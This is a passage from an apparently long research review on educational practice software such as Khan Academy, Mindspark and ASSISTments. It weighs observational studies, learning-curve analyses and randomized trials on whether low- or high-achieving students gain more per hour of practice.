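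The study follows over 5,000 students across three years, with baselines for each student and each teacher, but it uses each student's own hours instead of the classmates' average. A change such as getting a tutor could therefore raise both a student's hours and her score. Each extra hour was associated with a gain of 0.006 SD on the state math test, and each extra skill with 0.003 SD. Khan Academy estimates that 18 more hours a year could roughly double a student's normal yearly progress. That is a smaller gain than it sounds, because the district's average score was rising by only about 3 points a year on a scale from 650 to 850.

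One check in the white paper was whether a student's practice next year predicts this year's score. Later practice can't cause an earlier score, so a clear relationship would suggest that good results lead students to practice more, or that some hidden factor affects both. There was no significant relationship.

The average gains agree well across the four analyses, but the pattern by prior achievement does not.

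| Analysis | Gain per hour | Gain per skill | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eames and colleagues, 1,000 schools | 0.0047 SD | 0.003 SD | High achievers per hour, closer to equal per skill |
| Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz, MAP test | – | about 0.003 SD | Similar across demographic groups |
| Khan Academy, Newark | 0.006 SD | 0.003 SD | Low achievers |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | 0.0072 SD | – | No clear difference, but imprecise |

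In Newark, students who started in the lowest of the state's five performance levels gained significantly more from practice than the others. For students who started at the level that meets state standards, an extra hour of practice had almost no effect, although mastering an extra skill still helped.

Khan Academy is cautious about this result. Its white paper gives three possible explanations: schools may have given low scorers extra tutoring while also increasing their use of Khan Academy, low scorers may really benefit more, or they may spend their time better, for instance by working on skills they missed in earlier grades. It considers the last two perhaps less likely than the first. The difference remained after controlling for everything a school or teacher did for all students in a given year, but such controls can't account for extra help that a teacher gives only to struggling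 students.

Another likely cause, which the white paper doesn't discuss, is regression to the mean. Khan Academy grouped students by their first test score in the data, which is also one of the results the model compares. Some students in the lowest group scored low because they had a bad day, and they will usually do better the next time whatever they practice. Some in the top group had a lucky day and will usually do worse. Because practice in the district was rising over the same years, the model would attribute some of the rebound at the bottom and some of the decline at the top to Khan Academy. This would produce the pattern Khan Academy found, with large gains per hour for weak students and almost none for strong ones. The top group was also small, since only 12% of students met the state standard in 2021–22.

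The difference could also be partly real. Newark supplemented regular math lessons with Khan Academy courses that follow Illustrative Mathematics, a grade-by-grade curriculum, whereas MAP Accelerator builds a separate plan from each student's test score. A strong student who practices what the class is learning may spend much of the time on skills they already have, while a weaker classmate gets needed repetition. If so, high achievers gain more when the software lets them move ahead, and much of that advantage disappears when everyone practices the same material.

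The 2026 study is the better evidence on who gains more. It has about forty times as many students, its use of classmates' hours removes much of the bias from individual circumstances, and its test spans grade levels, so it can measure progress well above or below a student's grade. But average practice time was only 26 hours even in Newark's most intensive year, and neither study shows what happens when schools hold strong and weak students to the same practice time. The Tennessee trial came closer to this, since its students practiced in supervised daily sessions. It found no clear difference by starting score, but all of its students were behind grade level, so that result applies only to the lower part of the distribution.

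## Why might an hour of practice teach a struggling student less?

Evidence from ordinary classrooms conflicts on whether weaker students learn less per hour of practice. The national Khan Academy data suggest that they do, and the Newark data suggest the opposite. A struggling student might learn less in an hour because she gets through fewer problems than her classmates, learns less from each one, or spends the time on problems that are too hard or too easy for her. Researchers have measured learning per problem most closely, and it seems to differ between strong and weak students much less than most people would expect.

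### How much does one problem teach?

The best-known estimate comes from Kenneth Koedinger, who studies learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and three co-authors. In 2023 they analyzed 27 datasets from tutoring software, online courses and educational games, with 1.3 million records of practice by nearly 7,000 students. The students ranged from elementary school to college and studied mathematics, science, languages and computer science. The records show whether a student got each successive problem on a skill right on the first try.

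The researchers fitted a learning curve to these records:

log-odds of a correct answer = student's starting level + skill's ease + learning rate × earlier problems on that skill

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A student who is right 50% of the time has log-odds of 0, and one who is right 80% of the time has log-odds of 1.39. The same step in log-odds adds less accuracy for a student who is already near the top. A step of 0.09 takes a student from 50% to about 52%, but from 90% only to about 91%. The learning rate is the size of the step that each problem produces. In the model, it can vary by skill and by student, so the researchers could estimate how much faster some students learn than others.

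In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), a typical student started at about 65% correct, improved by 0.09 per problem, and needed about seven problems to reach 80%, which the researchers treated as mastery. A student at the 25th percentile of starting level needed about 13 problems, and a student at the 75th percentile needed about 4. If we instead rank students by learning rate and assume they all start at the same level, the 25th percentile student needs 8 problems and the 75th percentile student needs 7.

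The weaker student starts at about 55% correct, which is log-odds of 0.20, and has to gain 1.19 to reach 1.39. At 0.09 per problem, this takes 13 problems.

Koedinger and his co-authors concluded that achievement gaps come from unequal opportunities to learn, so more practice could help close them. But Koedinger says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the data all come from systems with favorable conditions, in which students are actively engaged and get immediate feedback. The finding therefore applies to students who are actually doing problems. It may also hold better for some subjects than others. KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners* reports that learning rates varied more in the six language datasets, including one on Chinese vocabulary, where success depends more on memory.

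Three replications found the same pattern. In the first, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali used data from MATHia, a math program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. The gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentile students ranged from 0.006 for the area of composite figures to 0.118 for the parts of quadrilaterals. Even the larger gap is only about a quarter of the average rate for that topic. They warn that the model is new and that its estimates of average starting levels were oddly uncertain.

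The second replication used exercises written by AI. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 366,000 answers from 7,161 students on Campus AI, an app that turns a student's own course materials into practice questions. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of starting level needed 12.2 and 2.8 problems to reach 80%, while those at the same percentiles of learning rate needed 8.3 and 7.0. The researchers work for the company behind the app, and one of them is Laurence Holt, who wrote about the 5 percent problem.

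The third study is the most useful for understanding struggling students because it separates two kinds of preparation. In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) studied 183 general chemistry students at two-year colleges in spring 2021 and 279 that fall. Three chemistry instructors rated how much math each skill required. In the spring, the typical student started at 76% correct on skills with no math and 36% on the most mathematical ones, but improved at least as fast on the mathematical skills. Students' math preparation did not correlate with their learning rate in either semester.

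Prior knowledge of chemistry was associated with how fast students learned (0.30 in the spring and 0.40 in the fall), but the difference in speed was small. A less prepared student needed about 17 problems to reach 80% on skills with a little math, and would have needed about 16 if she had learned at the rate of a better prepared student.

### Do students really learn at similar speeds?

The model can miss differences in how much students learn before they begin to practice. Koedinger and his co-authors measured learning rates after students had read a text or heard a lecture. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that some students learn much more from the same lecture, and the model counts this as a higher starting level. Suppose two students hear the same explanation of a topic they have never seen. Afterward, one gets 75% of the problems right and needs 3 or 4 more to reach 80%, while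 the other gets 55% right and needs 13. The model gives them nearly the same learning rate, though most people would say that the first student learns faster.

This is a strong objection to the claim that fast learners don't exist, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that practice helps everyone about equally. The chemistry results don't settle the question. Koedinger and his co-authors suggest that students who knew more chemistry learned slightly faster because they were relearning material from an earlier course. Those students could also be people who learn quickly in general, and who knew more chemistry for that reason.

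Skycak, who taught an accelerated math program in Pasadena, mentored a gifted seventh grader who did about 400 calculus problems in a year and got the top score on the Advanced Placement exam. The five students in Skycak's class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on the exam. The comparison shows that very fast learners exist, but such an unusual student is weak evidence about how the upper and lower halves of an ordinary class differ.

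Lee and colleagues point out that the model's answer also depends on which problems go into it. Some students practiced a skill a handful of times and others more than a hundred times, and the model fits a straight line to each. But people usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a line through 5 attempts will be steeper than a line through 100. Long practice sequences also dominate the data. In one online college course, the 16% of sequences that were longer than ten problems contained 80% of the answers.

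The researchers therefore refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. Across 20 datasets, the estimated spread in starting levels barely changed, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%. Nine datasets allowed them to fit short and long sequences separately, and in all nine, learning rates varied more in the short sequences.

The 118% rise is less of a refutation than it sounds because the average learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126. These medians allow a rough estimate of the effect. If learning rates follow a bell curve, a student at the 25th percentile would need about nine problems to get from 65% to 80%, and one at the 75th percentile about five. At the new average rate, students who start at 55% and 75% would need about nine and two problems to reach 80%. The difference in starting level would still matter more, but the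 difference in speed would no longer be trivial. Lee and colleagues stress that neither version of the estimate is the true one, and that how much students differ in learning rate remains an open question.

### From problems to hours

The learning curve shows improvement per problem, but schools schedule practice by time. In an interview with Korbey, Holt says that since all students learn at essentially the same rate when they get support, "It's just time on task." That follows only if students also get through problems at the same speed.

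The table below shows why, using invented students who each practice for an hour. It uses the 2023 study's figures of 4 and 13 problems per skill. The last column multiplies the number of skills mastered by the rise in accuracy on each, which is 5 percentage points for a student who starts at 75% and 25 for one who starts at 55%.

| Student | Time per problem | Problems in an hour | Skills mastered | Total rise in accuracy |
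|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 75% | 1 minute | 60 | 15 | 75 points |
| Starts at 55% | 1 minute | 60 | 4.6 | 115 points |
| Starts at 55%, works slowly | 2 minutes | 30 | 2.3 | 58 points |

If both students work at the same pace, the weaker one masters less than a third as many skills. A teacher reading the platform's reports would think she was learning far less. But her total gain in accuracy is larger, because her accuracy on each skill she mastered rose from 55% to 80%. Equal learning rates alone therefore don't explain why a struggling student would gain less on a test per hour. She falls behind in both skills mastered and total accuracy gained only when she also does fewer problems in the hour.

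Struggling students often have more work to do, too. Robin Corry, a Minnesota parent, told Korbey about two children who used IXL for homework. Wrong answers brought more problems of the same kind, so the same assignment might take 20 minutes for a student who was good at IXL and three hours for one who wasn't. The 2023 figures of 13 and 4 problems would account for only about a threefold difference, not a ninefold one. The rest would have to come from slower work, lapses of attention, and guesses that led to more problems. Some platforms let teachers choose this kind of design. *When the Finish Line Moves* describes an ASSISTments feature that gives students a similar problem after a wrong answer. The extra practice may be what a student needs, but it also makes the assignment longer with each mistake.

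The chemistry students who most needed practice did less of it. In the spring semester, a student at the 25th percentile of math preparation did about 1,300 practice problems, and one at the 75th percentile did about 1,570. Koedinger and colleagues call this perplexing, since the less prepared students were improving at about the same rate. A possible explanation is that a student who gets nearly half the problems wrong probably doesn't feel that she is making progress, even if her log-odds of answering correctly are rising.

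### Missing prerequisites and the wrong level

A student who can't find a common denominator will struggle to add 1/3 and 1/4, however many such problems the software gives her. If she is missing several skills like this, she spends much of the hour on problems she can't yet learn from.

The chemistry study gives some evidence that missing prerequisites don't slow learning, or at least that software can make up for them. Students with weak math learned the mathematical parts of chemistry as fast as anyone else, but the courseware gave them hints and feedback on the math when they needed it. The researchers think this support probably had a strong influence on learning rates. College chemistry students have at least finished high school math, however, and a seventh grader who never learned to multiply fractions may need much more than hints and feedback.

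Software can also give students work at the wrong level. *Learning Gains from Online Math Practice at Varying Difficulty Levels*, a study presented in April 2026, compares the gains associated with practice below, on and above grade level. It covers over 37,000 students from kindergarten to grade 8 in 10 states who used IXL.

- Lower-achieving students benefited from all three, and most from content on grade level.
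- Higher-achieving students benefited from content on and above grade level, and most from content above it. Practice below grade level didn't help them.

If missing prerequisites were the main obstacle, work from earlier grades should have helped low achievers most, but it didn't. This agrees with the experiment by Baloch, Kane and colleagues, in which an easier version of a math program sped up progress but didn't raise test scores. One possible reason is that low achievers are rarely behind on everything, so they can learn a good part of their own grade's material. Another is that teachers choose the content and may assign grade-level work to the low achievers they believe are ready for it, who would probably have improved more anyway. The IXL study can't rule this out because it did not randomly assign difficulty.

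The result for high achievers seems easier to interpret, because practicing what you already know should teach you little. It also fits the explanation suggested earlier for the Newark result, that strong students gain less when the software keeps them on the same material as their classmates.

### Practicing without progress

Wheel-spinning, in which a student keeps practicing a skill without mastering it, is the clearest way to waste an hour of practice. Beck and Gong coined the term in a 2013 paper on ASSISTments and Cognitive Tutor, an earlier version of MATHia. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten problems without mastery. Students who didn't master a skill quickly usually never mastered it, and wheel-spinning was associated with guessing and disengagement. Beck and Gong argued that mastery learning assumes the software can teach the skill to anyone who keeps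 trying. When a student lacks some knowledge that the software doesn't explain, more problems of the same kind won't teach it.

The data Lee and colleagues reanalyzed look consistent with this. In one fractions tutor for elementary students, the average learning rate was 0.142 per problem in sequences of up to ten problems and essentially zero in longer ones. In an online computer science course, it was 0.157 in short sequences and 0.013 in long ones.

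But average accuracy can stay flat even when students are learning. In a mastery system, students who learn a skill quickly leave the sequence, so those still there at the 15th problem are mostly the slow ones. Average accuracy may therefore stay at 50% from the 5th problem to the 15th while every remaining student improves. When researchers at Carnegie Learning split the data from Cognitive Tutor into groups of students, they found learning in about 70% of the skills, including many that had looked flat. Students who keep practicing a skill they already know also produce a flat curve, since they have little left to gain. So we can't tell from the flat curves how common wheel-spinning is, or how much of the gap per hour it explains.

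The opposite error, passing a student who hasn't learned the skill, may matter as much. ASSISTments passes students once they get three answers in a row right. A student who gets 55% of problems right and isn't improving will still pass by luck after about 11 problems on average. At 75%, she will pass after 5 or 6. Weak students therefore haven't learned some of the skills they "master". The table above would predict that a mastered skill is worth more on the test for weak students than for strong ones, and these false passes may be one reason it isn't. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a similar rule in an experiment. It led more students to get three answers in a row right, but on its own it didn't improve their scores on a later test.

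### Guessing, hints and confusing software

Many students find ways to get through problems without learning from them. Ryan Baker, who studies student behavior in tutoring software, called this "gaming the system". It includes clicking each answer until one works and asking for hints until the software gives the answer away. In a 2004 study, Baker and his co-authors observed students using Cognitive Tutor in class. Students who often gamed the system scored lower on the final test than others who had started with the same knowledge. Gaming was much more strongly linked to low learning than any other off-task behavior, such as chatting with a neighbor.

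This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a student who is lost has more reason to guess. A later experiment by Baker's group gives firmer evidence. When a student gamed the software, a cartoon character looked displeased and gave her extra exercises on the material she had skipped. Students gamed less, and those who got many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than students who game usually do. Some of the difference may be due to the students themselves, though, since not all of them would have worked through the exercises with equal care.

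Jonathan Regino, a math supervisor in Pennsylvania, described a cruder version to Korbey. Students in his district noticed that IXL repeated its questions, so they raced through each set taking screenshots, then went through it again and scored 100%. The platform would have recorded this as practice and perhaps as mastery.

A 2003 review by Vincent Aleven and colleagues found that students who use on-demand help well tend to learn more, but that many ignore help when they need it or use it to avoid thinking. This hurts weak students most, because they need help more often and have to recognize that they need it. Offering hints earlier doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Contextual factors affecting hint utility* describes a summer experiment on ASSISTments and a later attempt to replicate it. In the summer experiment, students who could get hints in the first three problems took significantly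 longer to finish and did no better.

The software is partly to blame. Stacy Marple, a WestEd researcher who has studied several online programs, told Education Next about a seventh grader who had to use "the principles of equivalency and inverse operations" to isolate a variable. The student clicked each answer in turn, and when Marple asked whether she knew what the question meant, she replied, "Umm, not really." The program had no way to look up a word like "isolate". To a researcher reading the logs, she would look the same as a student who wasn't trying.

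In the other classroom, the program had videos that explained difficult concepts, but it counted watching one as a hint and took points off. A student who lost enough points might have to start the problem set again. Few students watched the videos. Some students do use hints just to get the answers, and the penalty is presumably meant to stop that, but it falls hardest on those who need an explanation, since a strong student can finish the set without hints.

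Marple's examples are convincing because they are specific, but they come from two classrooms, and nobody seems to have measured how much such faults reduce learning. They would also be much easier to fix than missing knowledge or poor study habits, because providing a glossary and free videos doesn't require the student to change.

### Self-regulation

Nearly everything above is easier for a student who can manage her own learning. Self-regulation means planning your study, noticing when you are confused, seeking help and persisting without being told to. A teacher does some of this for a class by setting the pace and spotting the child who has stopped writing. With software, students mostly have to do it themselves, so we might expect those with weak self-regulation to lose more when a computer takes over part of the lesson.

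Students who regulate their learning well get better results, but this doesn't show that teaching self-regulation would raise results. Success may make students more organized, and a calm home or a good earlier school could produce both self-regulation and good results.

*A Learning Strategy Intervention to Promote Self-Regulation, Growth Mindset, and Performance* (Mostafa, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 32 sections of algebra and calculus at a historically Black university. Each instructor taught one section with lessons on learning strategies, such as self-testing and managing effort, and another without them. Among the 485 students who completed the surveys, those who reported better self-regulation at the start did better in the course. But the lessons didn't improve self-regulation, and their direct effect on performance was negative.

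This was a light program in ordinary college classes, and it measured self-regulation from students' own reports, so it doesn't prove that self-regulation can't be taught. We would have learned more if the lessons had changed students' habits but not their scores. Aleven's group came closer to this test with the Help Tutor, an addition to a geometry program that alerted students when they asked for hints too quickly or didn't ask when they should. Students got better at using hints, and stayed better after the researchers turned the feature off, but they didn't learn more geometry.

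So the evidence that self-regulation causes the gap is weaker than the popularity of this explanation suggests. Self-regulation predicts who does well, but it is hard to teach, and when researchers have improved one part of it, students' performance in the subject hasn't improved. Changing the software or the classroom so that students need less self-regulation may be more promising than trying to improve theirs.

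### Why structured software might help weak students most

Older research predicts the opposite of a high-achiever advantage. In *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed studies of aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the effect of a teaching method depends on the characteristics of the learner. Most of the specific interactions were inconsistent from one study to the next. The most durable pattern was that ability matters less for the result when teaching breaks a task into small steps and tells students what to do next. When students have to organize the work themselves, the able ones benefit and the others fall behind.

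According to cognitive load theory, people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A novice solving an equation has to remember the rules, choose one, and keep track of the steps, which leaves little attention for learning the method. A worked example removes most of this burden. An expert already has the method in long-term memory as a single unit, so the same example is extra reading that can get in the way. Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect. In one of their experiments, inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but this advantage shrank and then reversed as they gained experience.

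Practice software does much of what these theories recommend for novices. It splits a subject into small skills, gives feedback after each answer and selects what comes next. By this reasoning, low achievers should gain more than high achievers from an hour of software. The chemistry courseware is close to the ideal, giving a lot of help at the start of each topic and less as students improve. Weaker students using it learned about as fast as stronger ones.

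But much of the help in typical programs is optional, and some programs have no worked examples at all. A hint button gives structure only to students who press it at the right moment, and a video only to those who watch it. A program can therefore be highly structured in its sequence of problems but almost unstructured in its teaching. In Cronbach and Snow's terms, the structured sequence would favor weak students and the unstructured teaching would favor strong ones, so two programs labeled adaptive could have opposite effects on the gap.

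The expertise reversal effect also means that a program can equalize gains partly by holding strong students back. If it makes every student go through each step, a strong student may learn less per hour than she would from harder problems with no help. This could be part of the reason an extra hour on Khan Academy did almost nothing for the Newark students who already met the state standard.

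## What have randomized trials of learning software found for weak and strong students?

Randomized trials give little support to the claim that high achievers gain more from learning software. In most of the trials that compared students by prior achievement, weak and strong students gained about the same, and in two of them weak students gained more. But these results come mainly from poor schools in India, China and the Dominican Republic, where many of the stronger students are also behind grade level. Most of the trials were also too small to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

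### Equal gains in Delhi

One of the most influential trials tested Mindspark, adaptive software from the Indian company Educational Initiatives. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education?*, recruited 619 students from five public middle schools in Delhi, nearly all of them in grades 6 to 9. A lottery gave about half of them a free place, which normally cost about $3 a month, at an after-school Mindspark center. Each center offered 90-minute sessions six days a week. Students spent half of each session alone at a computer and the other half in a group of about 15, where an instructor helped with homework and reviewed basic ideas. The sessions did not replace any school lessons.

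The software used a diagnostic test to choose work at each student's level, whatever grade the student was in. Few students were ready for their own grade's math. The average sixth grader was about 2.5 grades behind and the average ninth grader about 4.5, and students in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels.

Lottery winners attended 58% of the sessions, or about 50 days, and spent roughly 37 hours on the software, divided among math, Hindi and English. After four and a half months, they scored 0.36 SD higher in math and 0.22 SD higher in Hindi than students who lost the lottery. The version that Muralidharan and colleagues published in 2019 gives 0.37 and 0.23. These gains are large by Kraft's benchmarks. They were about the same at every starting level, both when the researchers split each grade into thirds and when they compared winners with losers at each percentile of starting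 scores.

The lottery losers, who did not get the program, improved their math scores by 0.36 SD on average, but the weakest third made no detectable progress in either subject. If that third gained nothing in math, the other two-thirds must have gained about 0.54 SD on average. The program's 0.36 SD gain therefore increased the stronger students' progress by about two-thirds, and it took the weakest students from no progress to the average progress made without it.

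However, the gap in scores widened as much with the program as without it. Without it, the stronger students pulled ahead of the weakest third by 0.54 SD. With it, the stronger students gained 0.90 SD and the weakest third gained 0.36 SD, again a difference of 0.54 SD. To help weak students catch up, schools would have to give them more hours on the program than strong students, or offer it only to them.

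The students in this trial were volunteers who had scored about 0.15 SD higher on school exams than classmates who didn't take part. The 0.36 SD gain also includes any effect of the instructors. Muralidharan and colleagues think the software produced most of the gain, because a trial of after-school tutoring without software, run in Delhi at the same time, found no effect. In that program, tutors taught grade-level material to groups of up to 20 students for two hours a day, six days a week. Extra time with an adult seems to have done little for students who weren't ready for the material. The comparison is indirect because the two programs had different staff and students.

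### Equal gains in government schools

Muralidharan and Singh tested Mindspark as a replacement for ordinary lessons in government schools in Rajasthan. They paired 80 schools by size and randomly chose one school in each pair to get the software. About 6,500 students in grades 1 to 8 had six Mindspark periods a week, three in math and three in Hindi, each lasting 35 to 40 minutes. In the primary grades, these periods replaced about a quarter of the math and Hindi lessons. In the middle grades, about half of the Mindspark time came from math and Hindi and the rest from other subjects. There weren't enough computers for everyone, so some students worked in pairs, and weaker students had priority for their own computer.

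Muralidharan and Singh found that learning software raised scores by 0.22 SD in math and 0.20 SD in Hindi after 18 months, and that these gains differed little by starting level. When they split each grade into fifths by starting score, they found no significant differences in math, while the estimates in Hindi were larger for weaker students. In schools without the software, each fifth learned faster than the one below it. The same pattern appeared when they grouped students by their starting score in the other subject, so it isn't just regression to the mean.

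Because the software replaced lessons here, the measured gain is what students learned in a Mindspark period minus what they would have learned in the lesson it replaced. Weak and strong students can therefore have equal gains without learning equally from the software. Suppose a lesson adds 4 points to a strong student's score and 1 point to a weak student's, and switching to Mindspark adds 2 more points for each. The Mindspark period then adds 6 points for the strong student and 3 for the weak one. Strong students in Rajasthan learned more from ordinary schooling, so they probably learned more from the software too.

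This reasoning assumes that the replaced lessons were as useful as the rest. Teachers said they made up the time by covering material faster and cutting revision, so students may have lost less than they would have by missing average lessons. The equal gains in Delhi are easier to interpret because the software there did not replace any lessons.

### Larger gains for weak students

Mindspark may help weak students because it matches the work to each student's level. In *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, de Barros and Ganimian (2021) tested this by giving the software to 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 and randomly assigning them either work at their own level or only work for their grade. The trial took place in 15 "model" public schools in Rajasthan, which serve disadvantaged areas but admit students by an entrance exam. Despite the exam, the average sixth grader was working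 at a fourth-grade level.

After nine months, students given work at their own level scored 0.05 SD higher on average, which was not statistically significant. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the difference was 0.22 SD. That quarter's gain alone would raise the overall average by about 0.05 SD, which implies that the other three-quarters gained almost nothing on average from having work matched to their level.

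Unlike the Delhi trial, this one doesn't measure the effect of having the software, because both groups had it. Matching the software to students' levels could help weak students more than strong ones, even if the software overall helps strong students more, for instance because they already learn a lot from the grade-level version.

The estimate of 0.22 SD is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the students used the software for less than 329 minutes, or about five and a half hours, over nine months. A gain of 0.22 SD in that time is 0.04 SD per hour, more than eight times the average that Eames and colleagues found in American classrooms and even above the 0.02 to 0.03 SD that students in Delhi gained per hour of math on the software. About 29% of the students missed the final test, which left around 270 in the lowest quarter. That quarter's gain was significant only at the 10% level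 after the researchers corrected for testing several groups. When they ranked students by the software's diagnostic test instead, weaker students again gained more, but the result was no longer significant after the correction.

The trial's results also conflict with the American evidence from Baloch, Kane and colleagues and from IXL, where easier work wasn't the most helpful kind for weak students. The Indian students may have been too far behind to learn much from grade-level problems.

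The clearest American evidence that weak students gain more comes from a trial of ASSISTments in Maine, where every seventh grader already had a laptop to take home. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments for math homework or keep their usual homework. The analysis covered 2,850 seventh graders in 43 schools. Students used the program for less than 10 minutes a night, three or four nights a week, or at most about 24 hours over the school year. ASSISTments students scored 0.18 SD higher than the comparison group on a year-end standardized test, and students with low prior achievement gained the most.

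The software gave students immediate feedback and hints, which probably matter most to those who make the most mistakes. On paper, a student who misunderstands a method may repeat the same error ten times before the teacher sees it. Teachers also received training and reports showing which problems their students had missed. The trial can't separate the effect of the training and reports from that of the feedback, so weak students may have gained more partly because their teachers knew better whom to help.

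### No clear difference in China, Russia and the Dominican Republic

The largest set of trials comes from China. Huang, Mo and colleagues, in *Computer Technology in Education*, pooled five randomized trials with 16,856 primary school students. Most were in poor rural areas of Shaanxi and Qinghai, and the rest attended private schools in Beijing for the children of migrant workers. Students had two 40-minute sessions a week in math, Chinese or both, for one or two semesters. They worked in pairs on games that drilled basic skills. Supervisors could help with the computers but not with the lessons.

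Test scores rose by 0.10 SD overall. In the programs that taught only math, the stronger half of students gained 0.11 SD in math and the weaker half gained 0.01 SD more. In the program that taught only Chinese, the stronger half gained 0.13 SD in Chinese and the weaker half gained 0.08 to 0.09 SD more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Unlike Mindspark, this software gave the same content to every student in a grade. So weak students can gain as much as strong ones even when the software doesn't adapt to them, at least when it teaches basic skills that many students in the school are missing.

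*Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues, 2022), the dosage experiment mentioned earlier, randomly assigned 343 schools in Russia, with one third-grade class in each, to three groups. Teachers in one group assigned 20 to 25 minutes of software homework a week in math and the same in Russian language, teachers in another assigned twice as much, and teachers in the third assigned only ordinary homework. The software replaced pencil-and-paper exercises, and students reported the same total homework time in all three groups. After about five months, both doses had raised math scores by about 0.10 SD. In Russian language, the lower dose may have helped slightly and the higher dose had no effect.

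The results by starting level were less clear. The math gains of students above and below the median didn't differ significantly at the lower dose, but the difference was marginally significant at the higher dose. Math gains were also somewhat larger in the middle and at the top of the distribution of final scores than at the bottom. This hints at an advantage for strong students, although students who finished with high scores didn't necessarily start with them. The software company couldn't supply complete usage data, so it isn't possible to check whether weak students did as much of the assigned work as strong ones.

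The Dominican trial had the largest average gain of the three. In *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, Lopez and Pineda (2026) tested ALEKS, an adaptive math program, with 1,333 ninth graders in 38 classrooms. ALEKS replaced two of the seven weekly hours of math in half of the classrooms, and the median student used it for 14 hours over the school year. After six months, students with the software scored 0.29 to 0.31 SD higher than those without it. They were ahead at all starting levels, but Lopez and Pineda only plotted the results by starting level and didn't report a test of whether the gains differed between levels.

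The 0.29 to 0.31 SD gain also comes from only ten classrooms. In the other nine classrooms with ALEKS, some students also got small-group tutoring, and the gain was 0.09 SD and not statistically significant. The average gain across all 19 classrooms was about 0.19 SD, which may be a better estimate of the software's effect unless the tutoring did harm.

Muralidharan and Singh cite a large trial by Ferman, Finamor and Lima in which Khan Academy replaced some ordinary math teaching in Brazilian public schools. The average effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The average alone provides little evidence about the gap between weak and strong students, because an average near zero can occur when nobody gains or when one group gains while another loses.

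Some trials compare students by social background instead. A French experiment found similar gains for privileged and disadvantaged students, and the two Mindspark trials, in Delhi and in Rajasthan government schools, found no difference in gains by family income and education. Like the demographic comparisons described earlier, these results are weak evidence about whether gains differ by prior achievement.

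The table summarizes the trials that compared students by starting level.

| Trial | Students | Use of the software | What it replaced | Average gain | Gain by starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindspark centers, Delhi | 619, mostly grades 6–9 | About 37 hours, three subjects | Nothing | 0.36 SD math, 0.22 SD Hindi | About equal |
| Mindspark, government schools in Rajasthan | About 6,500 with the software, grades 1–8 | Six periods a week scheduled for 18 months | Some lessons | 0.22 SD math, 0.20 SD Hindi | About equal in math, perhaps larger for weak students in Hindi |
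| Mindspark at each student's level, model schools in Rajasthan | 1,528, grades 6–8 | Median of 5.5 hours | The same software at grade level | 0.05 SD math, not significant | 0.22 SD for the lowest quarter, about zero for the rest |
| ASSISTments, Maine | 2,850, grade 7 | Under 10 minutes a night, 3–4 nights a week | Usual homework | 0.18 SD math | Larger for weak students |
| Five trials, China | 16,856, grades 3–6 | 80 minutes a week per subject | Nothing in some schools, school time in others | 0.10 SD overall | No significant difference |
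| Homework software, Russia | 6,253, grade 3 | 20–25 or 40–50 minutes a week per subject | Paper homework | About 0.10 SD math | No clear difference |
| ALEKS, Dominican Republic | 1,333, grade 9 | Median of 14 hours | Two of seven weekly math hours | 0.29–0.31 SD math | Gains at all levels, no reported test |

### How large a difference could the trials detect?

The Chinese trials could reliably detect a difference in math gains between the weaker and stronger halves of students only if it was at least about 0.11 SD, which is as large as the average gain. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, was 0.04 SD, and a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trials would probably have detected a difference if weak students had gained nothing, but probably not if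 they had gained half as much as strong ones.

Compared with a gain of 0.11 SD for the stronger half, the weaker half could plausibly have gained anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20 SD. In Chinese, the weaker half gained about two-thirds more than the stronger half, but even this difference wasn't statistically significant.

These estimates are more precise than the rule of thumb given earlier suggests, because that rule applies when researchers assign individual students at random. When they assign whole schools, much of the uncertainty about the average effect comes from differences between schools, such as a better principal or a richer village. These differences affect weak and strong students in the same school alike, so they mostly cancel out when researchers compare the two groups. In the Chinese math programs, the standard error was 0.04 SD both for the average effect and for the difference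 in effects between the weaker and stronger halves of students.

The Delhi trial assigned students individually, and only 533 took both tests. If starting scores explain half of the variation in final scores, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in gains between the weaker and stronger halves only if it was at least about 0.34 SD, almost as large as the average gain of 0.36 SD. The gains looked similar at every percentile, but weak students could have gained 0.26 SD and strong students 0.46 SD without the difference being statistically significant.

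Statistically significant results from small groups also tend to exaggerate the true effect, because only a large estimate reaches significance when the group is small. The 0.22 SD estimate for the lowest quarter of students in the model schools is probably too high for this reason. But De Barros and Ganimian chose in advance to compare students by sex, grade and starting score, which makes the result much stronger evidence than if they had tried many groupings and reported the best one.

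Typical use of Khan Academy in American classrooms raises scores by about 0.03 SD a year. Detecting a difference that small between weak and strong students would take about 14 times as much data as the Chinese math comparison had. So the trials can't rule out an advantage for high achievers as small as the ones Eames and colleagues were looking for.

### Why the choice of test matters

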